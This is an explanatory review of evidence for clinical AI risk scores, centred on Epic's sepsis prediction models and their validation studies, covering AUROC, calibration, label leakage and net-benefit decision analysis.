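# Evidence that clinical AI tools improve patient outcomes: from prediction accuracy to outcome trials

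## How a risk score is meant to help a patient

An AI risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a given event, such as sepsis, sudden deterioration or death, within a given time. Hospitals run these models on the patient's electronic health record. According to the US government's guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, this record holds the diagnoses, vital signs, test results, medications and progress notes that staff enter over time. Software computes the score from these entries and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a set level. The alert is meant to lead to earlier treatment and a better outcome for the patient.

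Sepsis is the usual example. The standard definition, which *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* quotes, is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis causes up to a fifth of all deaths worldwide, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. No single test is enough to diagnose it. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes the main treatment guidelines, tells doctors not to rule sepsis in or out on one biomarker. Delaying treatment also seems to increase the risk of death. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour treatment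 is delayed. That figure is an association, but it explains why hospitals want a warning.

Many hospitals get their sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software. Epic released the model in 2018 and a rebuilt second version in 2022. By August 2025 the second version was running in 731 hospitals, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Every 15 minutes it scores each adult in the emergency department or a hospital bed from 0 to 100, using age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each health system tunes the model on its own past patients and chooses the score that triggers an alert.

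Early warning scores are simpler than AI tools and came before them. They add up points for abnormal vital signs, and nurses can work them out on paper. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) uses six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness or new confusion. Each adds up to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A patient who scores 5 or 6 should get an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or acute team nurse. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should come at once. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends NEWS2 and a few similar scores for sepsis screening in hospital, so an AI score has to improve on an existing chart that comes with instructions for staff.

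### From prediction to benefit

The Royal College of Physicians built its score on the premise that a patient's outcome depends on early detection, a timely response and a competent one. Prediction can only supply the detection. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, put the same point in causal terms: a tool must change what clinicians do, and that change must improve outcomes. For a sepsis alert, this takes six links:

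- The score is right.
- It is right early enough to matter.
- Staff learn something from it that they did not know.
- They act on it.
- The action helps the patient.
- The gain exceeds the harm of false alarms.

Any one of the six links can fail even when the other five work. For example, an accurate alert has no effect if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, or if it arrives in time but nobody opens it.

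The first question is whether the score is right. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert level that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. The AUROC depends heavily on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 for the same model when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to the situation of a nurse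 looking at one score at one moment.

Timing varied even more between hospitals. Among the cases the model caught, the score crossed the alert level a median of 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and 10.3 hours before at Oregon Health & Science University. At Emory, a quarter of the caught cases had about 40 minutes' warning or less. Some patients fall ill too fast for any warning. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is back, and at the University of Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period.

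Even when a score gives an early warning, the doctor may already suspect sepsis. To check, Wong and colleagues instead measured the lead time to the first sign of a clinician's suspicion: an order for antibiotics, a culture of blood or another body fluid, or a lactate test, which helps to show how badly the circulation is failing. By this measure, Oregon's median lead fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and there was no lead in at least a quarter of the cases it caught. Doctors usually suspect sepsis some time before placing an order, so even these figures probably overstate the score's lead.

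Epic's first version did much worse on this test. Kamran and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they removed predictions made after treatment had begun. What accuracy it had seems to have come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. For the second version, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they kept only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

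Even when a warning is early and tells staff something new, someone still has to act on it. The systematic review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found that studies deal inconsistently with who receives the alert, what level triggers escalation and whether staff can manage the volume. Wong and colleagues estimate that a health system would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that it catches within the next 12 hours. NEWS2 specifies who should respond to each range of scores, but a hospital using an AI score has to decide this itself. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests a bedside huddle of doctors and nurses after a positive screen, though it rates the evidence for this as low certainty.

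The benefit of acting on an alert is less certain than the urgency around sepsis suggests. The Campaign recommends antibiotics within an hour when a patient probably has sepsis or is in septic shock, the form with dangerously low blood pressure. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they remain concerned. If infection is unlikely, they should hold off on antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient. The panel rates the evidence for all of these time limits as very low certainty. A patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis before the alert will often be a possible or unlikely case, for which the guidelines recommend investigation or monitoring before treatment. A few hours' warning may therefore help less than the figure of 4% an hour implies, since that figure comes from patients who did have sepsis.

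Risk scores also produce false alarms. Dutta and colleagues looked for the alert level that best balanced missed cases against false alarms at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. That level caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all 198,494 encounters, and only 11.4% of the flagged ones involved sepsis. In under six months, it flagged roughly 42,000 encounters, about 37,000 of them without sepsis. How false alarms affect patients depends on the response. A quick look takes up a nurse's time. If doctors start antibiotics, many patients get a drug they do not need, with the toxicity and bacterial resistance that *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* weighs against the benefits of early treatment. Fluids also carry risks, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells doctors to reassess patients often to avoid giving too much or too little.

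The number of patients a score can help shrinks at each step between the alert and the outcome. An alert level might catch 60 of 100 patients with sepsis. For illustration, if staff had not yet suspected sepsis in half of those 60, acted promptly on half of the remaining 30, and saved one in twenty of the last 15 by treating them earlier, the score would prevent less than one death. At the sepsis rate in the Wong study, 100 cases correspond to about 3,000 hospital encounters. A score with that effect could be worth having, but a study would need a very large number of patients to detect the benefit.

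### Kinds of evidence and kinds of outcome

Studies of risk scores differ in how much of this chain they test. A retrospective test applies the model to stored records of past patients. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. In silent running, the hospital runs the score on live data but hides the output from staff, as Mass General Brigham did between March and August 2024. A live study shows staff the output and records what they do with it. An outcome trial compares care with and without the tool, normally by random assignment, and measures what happens to patients. Only an outcome trial tests the whole chain. Dutta and colleagues warn that good performance in silent running does not necessarily mean clinical benefit, and Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure an effect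 on deaths.

Running a model silently, with its output hidden from staff, can show a hospital that the model works poorly on its patients before anyone relies on it. Joshi and colleagues describe a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that got worse in a silent trial because the new patients differed in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, and the data came in a different format. Hiding the output also keeps alerts from affecting the labels used to judge the model. Researchers usually label a case as sepsis from the record, and the label requires that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff can see an alert, it may prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The Wong study could have this problem because its hospitals were already using the alerts, although recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the new model arrived,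 which counts against a large effect. Practice varies, and the preprint *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care.

What a study measures matters as much as its design. A process measure records what staff did, such as how quickly they gave the first antibiotic dose after an alert. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for what matters to patients. A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death within 30 days. Surrogates can mislead. In septic shock, very low blood pressure is dangerous and drugs can raise it, yet the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends a target mean pressure of 65 mm Hg rather than a higher one, and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. A tool that led staff to raise the pressure further would improve the reading without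 making the patient any safer.

Published accounts of "benefit" often don't distinguish between prediction, treatment and outcomes. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which reviews earlier studies, sorts patient-relevant benefits into six categories, including prediction itself, earlier treatment and better patient outcomes. Counting prediction as a benefit is generous, because it doesn't help a patient until somebody does something useful with it.

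### Why intensive care raises the stakes

An intensive care unit is a separate part of the hospital where specially trained staff treat life-threatening illness with close monitoring and organ support, such as a ventilator that breathes for the patient. Sterr, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) found these elements recurring across the 13 definitions of critical care they compared in *A Reflection on Current Definitions of Critical Care and Critical Illness*. Under the Japanese definitions in *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, one nurse looks after two patients in intensive care, compared with seven or ten on a general ward.

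A useful warning could save more lives in intensive care than anywhere else in the hospital, because the patients are so close to death, but it is also harder to give. Dutta and colleagues tested how well the Epic model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attributed the decline to how similar the patients are. An emergency department sees everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, which are easy to tell apart. In intensive care, nearly everyone already has abnormal vital signs and a high risk of sepsis, so a model has fewer differences to work with. It also has less to add, because a nurse is at or near the bedside and monitors run all day. Those monitors already sound so often that staff can stop responding to them, and a model's alerts would add to the number.

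Many intensive care patients are already being treated when an alert comes. If a patient is on antibiotics and a ventilator, the obvious responses are under way, and doctors can mostly only step up treatment with another litre of fluid, a stronger drug to raise blood pressure or a broader antibiotic. All of these can harm the patient. Ventilators can too, which is why the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends small breaths over large ones for patients with severe lung injury, on high-certainty evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) describes the constant need to balance stepping up organ support against the harm it can do, and argues that a weakly validated tool could plausibly add to the risk. While a false alarm on a ward may lead only to a blood test, in intensive care it can tip a close decision towards a treatment that the patient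 would have been better off without.

A score for these units therefore has to inform a specific decision. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, gives examples such as whether to call a senior doctor, change organ support, or revisit the goals of treatment with the family. Most of the studies it covers did not clearly link their alert levels to any such decision. Żerdziński and colleagues found a similar gap in 34 systematic reviews of AI in intensive care, which focused on discrimination and rarely addressed calibration (the agreement between predicted and actual risk) or clinical usefulness. None provided evidence of AI decision support in routine, regulated use.

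## Measuring accuracy: discrimination and calibration

Accuracy means two things for a risk score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who go on to have the event above those who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. Staff cannot work out from either measure how many alerts they will get or how many will be right, so it helps to start by counting both.

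### Counting right and wrong alerts

Three measures describe a score's accuracy at the alert level a hospital has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event.

In a hypothetical 10,000 patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day is one patient-day), sepsis develops on 2%. The score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and gives at most one alert per patient per day. It flags 160 of the 200 patient-days with sepsis and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 9,800 without sepsis, or 1,470.

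| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 1,470 | 1,630 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,330 | 8,370 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 160 divided by 1,630, or 9.8%, so staff get about nine false alerts for each true one. A hospital with 500 occupied beds has 10,000 patient-days in 20 days. Each day, its staff would see about 82 alerts, eight of them correct, and the score would miss another two cases. These figures are close to what Dutta and colleagues found for the second version of Epic's model at its best-balanced alert level, where specificity was 81%.

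Most alerts are false because there are 49 patient-days without sepsis for every one with it, so 15% of the days without sepsis is far more days than 80% of the days with it. If sepsis developed on 20% of patient-days, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 true alerts and 1,200 false ones, a positive predictive value of 57%. If it developed on 0.5%, the positive predictive value would be 2.6%. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's positive predictive value will hold for its own patients.

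Negative predictive value and overall accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is rare. In the example, 98% of patient-days are free of sepsis. When the score gives no alert, it is correct 99.5% of the time, which is only slightly higher. It classifies 85% of all patient-days correctly, while an alarm that never went off would classify 98% correctly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 performance measures and warned against overall accuracy, among others. They also point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the outcome, which nobody knows yet when the alert appears. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, so it is based on what the nurse knows at that point.

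### What the AUROC leaves out

Lowering the alert level raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because it catches more cases and sets off more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible alert level, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. If each patient who had the event is paired with each patient who did not, the AUROC equals the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher score. The example has 200 × 9,800 pairs, or 1.96 million.

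The AUROC does not reflect the alert burden because it is calculated from pairs of one patient-day with sepsis and one without, so the ratio of 49 to 1 does not affect it. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the example score has an AUROC of 0.91, which most readers would consider excellent. The AUROC would be the same whether sepsis developed on 20% of patient-days or on 0.5%, but the positive predictive value would be 57% at the higher rate and 2.6% at the lower.

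The AUROC also covers all alert levels, while a hospital has to pick one. Suppose the hospital decides that nine false alerts for each true one is too many, and raises the level until half of the alerts are right. On the same bell curves, the score would then catch about 48 of the 200 cases and miss the other 152, with about 48 false alerts, but the AUROC would still be 0.91.

A sepsis model's alerts can be correct more often at a hospital where its AUROC is lower. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each, 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth developed sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon. Oregon's alerts were correct more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar reversal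 within one set of encounters when they changed the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 and the positive predictive value 6.8% under SEP-1, the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, compared with 0.89 and 11.4% under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research.

A high AUROC is good evidence that a score ranks patients well, but it is not evidence about workload or benefit. Some researchers conclude that the AUROC is misleading for rare events and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, and their position seems better. They argue that the AUROC measures ranking properly, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve changes with how common the event is and does not directly account for patients who are correctly not flagged. They also say that no AUROC is high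 enough to show that a model is useful. They recommend reporting the AUROC alongside a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks in patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives.

### When the ranking is right and the risks are wrong

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a hypothetical group of ten patients, two develop sepsis. Each of three models assigns one predicted risk to both of those patients and a lower one to the other eight.

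| Model | Predicted risk, two patients with sepsis | Predicted risk, eight without | AUROC | Cases expected | Patients above a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2 |
| B | 4% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 90% | 1.0 | 9.1 | 10 |

All three models rank the two patients who developed sepsis above all the others. Adding up a model's predicted risks gives its expected number of cases, and only model A's total is close to the actual two. Model B's risks are all wrong, since both patients given 4% developed sepsis and none of those given 1% did. Doctors who treat any patient with a predicted risk above 10% would treat the right two patients using model A, nobody using model B and everybody using model C.

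Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would not change the AUROC, but surgeons would then choose the smaller operation even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

Researchers check calibration at several levels of detail. The simplest is calibration in the large, which compares the number of events with the number the model predicted. When tested on 894 women, ADNEX ranked them well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low on average, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted.

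Calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. Researchers fit this equation to the test data:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%. These predictions are too extreme, which often happens when developers fit a model too closely to their own data. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right. To measure the overall shift, researchers fix *b* at 1 and estimate *a*, which was 0.81 for ADNEX. The real odds were therefore about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of roughly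 20%. Since 10% is a common threshold for the larger operation, an error of this size would change some women's treatment.

A calibration curve shows the most detail. Researchers sort patients by predicted risk, often into ten groups, and plot the share of each group that had the event against the group's average prediction. A well-calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The curve can show that a model overstates low risks and understates high ones, errors that might cancel out in a single average. Recalibration adjusts the predictions with *a* and *b* from local data and can correct much of this error. It keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

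Sepsis models can also be poorly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for primary care that its developers also tested on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital. Its AUROC there was 0.84, but sepsis was 1.5 times as common as the model predicted. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the Epic model's score to run from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk. That gap was larger than the average patient's risk, since only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. The same score can also mean different things in different places. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

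### How accuracy gets inflated

Much of the problem comes from the sepsis label, which depends on staff ordering a culture and giving antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. Flagging such a patient would count as a false alarm and missing one would count as a true negative, even though these patients most needed a warning. A score can therefore have a high AUROC because it predicts what doctors are about to order, which is easier than finding the cases they would miss.

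A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the outcome is defined. In the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, there were 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, and 2,366 under SEP-1. The same model's AUROC on these encounters ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

The label's timing also matters, because studies measure how early a warning is from the moment the patient meets the definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning time in the 2026 Wong study was 4.2 hours at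 MetroHealth and shorter at Emory, so a typical "early" alert might have come after these clinicians would have started treatment. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians answering a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy ward.

Accuracy also rises when the model can use information that exists only because doctors have already acted. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on the first version of Epic's model, which used antibiotics as an input. They calculated accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, each time using the patient's highest score but cutting off the record at an earlier point. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture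 or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row's favorable result includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The bottom row comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants from a warning. This matters for most patients, because a sign of treatment came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 85% of cases.

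Leakage probably explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is also harder, with less information in the record. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is more than half the size of the drop in Epic's model.

The same problem may affect models for intensive care. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a scoping review, found that many supposed early warning models in this setting use measurements taken close to the onset of sepsis, or severity scores designed to identify organ failure that has already begun. Several kinds of model had AUROCs above 0.9. Because sepsis is defined by organ failure, a model that takes organ failure as an input has a much easier task than giving early warning.

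The bias from repeated scoring is harder to spot. Most studies keep only each patient's highest score, so patients with more readings have more chances to be flagged. An alarm that went off at random on one reading in a hundred would flag 18% of patients with 20 readings and 63% of those with 100. If the patients with more readings were also the ones who got sepsis, this random alarm would seem to predict it.

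Tuttle and colleagues explain how this comparison can favour the model. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay did not count. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these patients left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The model gave six false alerts for each true one when judged per patient, and 24 when each prediction was judged on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The researchers also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. With silencing, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct alert.

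The bias can also lower the AUROC. In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. Patients without sepsis may therefore have had many more scores to take the highest from, which might be why the AUROC ended up below chance. The 0.62 is also not typical of results calculated per prediction. With a 12-hour window, Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for versions of the model that each hospital had tuned, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version and compared patients at the same hour of their stay.

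Including many patients who were unlikely to have the event can also raise the AUROC. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up three quarters of the sepsis cases. Age has a similar effect. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 in patients under 34, of whom 0.7% had sepsis, and 0.75 in those over 69, of whom 7% did.

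Finally, a model usually looks best at the hospital that supplied its data, because it has learned that hospital's patients, practices and record-keeping. External validation checks for this by testing the model on data from elsewhere. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 intensive care studies and found that only 24% had done it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across three independent studies covering 11 sites.

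Results vary widely around that average. In one of the three studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two lowest results came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Other sepsis models also vary widely. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, pooled 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead and found an average AUROC of 0.93. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, was 0.69 to 0.99.

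### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's first sepsis model, which was already running in hundreds of US hospitals. The study retrospectively tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

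In the same study, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to look into 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one patient whose treatment the alert might have speeded up.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, the US public insurance programme. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis began. The NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's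 definition as based on treatment and care. By either description, Epic tested whether the model could predict which patients the hospital would treat or bill for sepsis, while the Michigan study tested whether it could predict when patients became ill, which is more useful to a doctor.

The second version replaced a fixed regression formula with a large set of decision trees. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. Testing on later patients is a fair way to measure how the model will perform at that hospital group, but it doesn't show how the same trained model would perform elsewhere.

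The table lists the main validations. All figures are per hospital encounter and use scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

| Study | Version | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 7% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | 4.9% | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 1.8–6.4% | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
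| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 1.8–6.4% | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11.4% |

The best evidence that the second version is better comes from the 2026 Wong study, because it tested both versions on the same patients with the same labels. The second version did better at all four health systems and at every alert level. It also did better in a 2025 emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi, cited by Dutta and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.77 for the first version. Comparisons between rows from different studies are less reliable. The first version's AUROC was 0.84 at one of the four systems in 2026 but 0.63 at Michigan in 2021, so much of the difference between studies comes from the patients and the labels.

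The new version also predicts more accurately than the old one before doctors act. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign of a clinician's suspicion, the new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. The old version did no better than chance on a similar test at Michigan.

The alerts have improved much less than the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues found no alert threshold at which more than half of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, they tried a separate threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. It caught 69% of sepsis cases but flagged 36% of the patients, and four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis.

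## Deciding when a prediction is worth acting on

What staff do when an alert goes off determines whether four false alarms for every correct one are too many. Decision analysis makes this judgement explicit by setting a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which staff should act, and then checking whether acting on the score would do more good than harm.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of developing sepsis. If the patient does develop it, acting on the alert brings a gain *G* compared with not acting. If the patient does not, acting brings a harm *H*, which can include side effects, cost, staff time and worry. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected gain is larger than the expected harm:

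*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The two sides are equal when *p* is *H*/(*H* + *G*), which is the decision threshold, *t*. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive it the same way in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. The odds of the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*), therefore equal *H*/*G*. If failing to treat a patient with sepsis is nine times as bad as treating one without it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

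Few doctors could put a number on *G* or *H*, but only the ratio matters, and they can estimate it by saying how many patients they would treat to help one. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) give the example of a urologist deciding which men to biopsy for prostate cancer. This urologist would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Some colleagues might biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%, but nobody should below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Hardly any patient would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. Researchers can then test a model at thresholds from 5% to 20% without settling on a single correct one.

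Evidence about the treatment can also set the threshold. In Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a hypothetical drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Among 100 patients with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

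A sepsis score needs a different threshold for each response. A blood test does little harm, so it is justified at a lower predicted risk than a broad-spectrum antibiotic or a litre of fluid. The range of plausible thresholds for antibiotics is wide because the evidence on how much a few hours' delay matters is weak.

Some researchers skip this step and choose the alert level that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this method because it implicitly sets the decision threshold at the event rate. If sepsis develops on 2% of patient-days, a hospital using this method accepts 49 needless responses for each needed one, whether the response is a blood test or a drug.

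### Weighing true alerts against false ones

Once there is a threshold, true and false alerts can go on the same scale. Each true positive (TP) brings a gain of *G* and each false positive (FP) a harm of *H*, so compared with treating no one, a policy's total gain is TP × *G* − FP × *H*. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, divide this by *G*, so that the unit becomes one correctly treated patient, and replace *H*/*G* with the odds of the threshold. Dividing by the number of patients, *N*, gives the net benefit:

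net benefit = (TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / *N*

A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding and treating 7 patients with the event in every 100, with no false alarms. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero.

The hypothetical alert rule from the previous section produced 160 true alerts and 1,470 false ones in 10,000 patient-days. At a threshold of 10%, a false alert counts for a ninth of a true one, so the false alerts cancel out 163 true ones, more than the rule produced. The net benefit is about −0.0003 per patient-day, and the hospital would do slightly better to ignore the alerts. At a threshold of 5%, a false alert counts for a nineteenth of a true one. The false alerts then cancel out 77 true ones and leave 83, for a net benefit of about 0.0083 per patient-day.

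| Decision threshold | Needless responses accepted per needed one | Net benefit of following the alerts | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 399 | 0.0156 | 0.0175 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0145 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0083 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0003 | −0.0889 |

The highest possible net benefit equals the event rate, here 0.02, which a perfect score would reach by flagging every case and nobody else. At a 5% threshold, the rule achieves 41% of that. Treating everyone would be far worse than treating no one, because it means 9,800 needless treatments to reach 200 patients. Treating everyone is better than using the alerts only when the treatment is so harmless that staff would accept hundreds of needless treatments to avoid missing one case.

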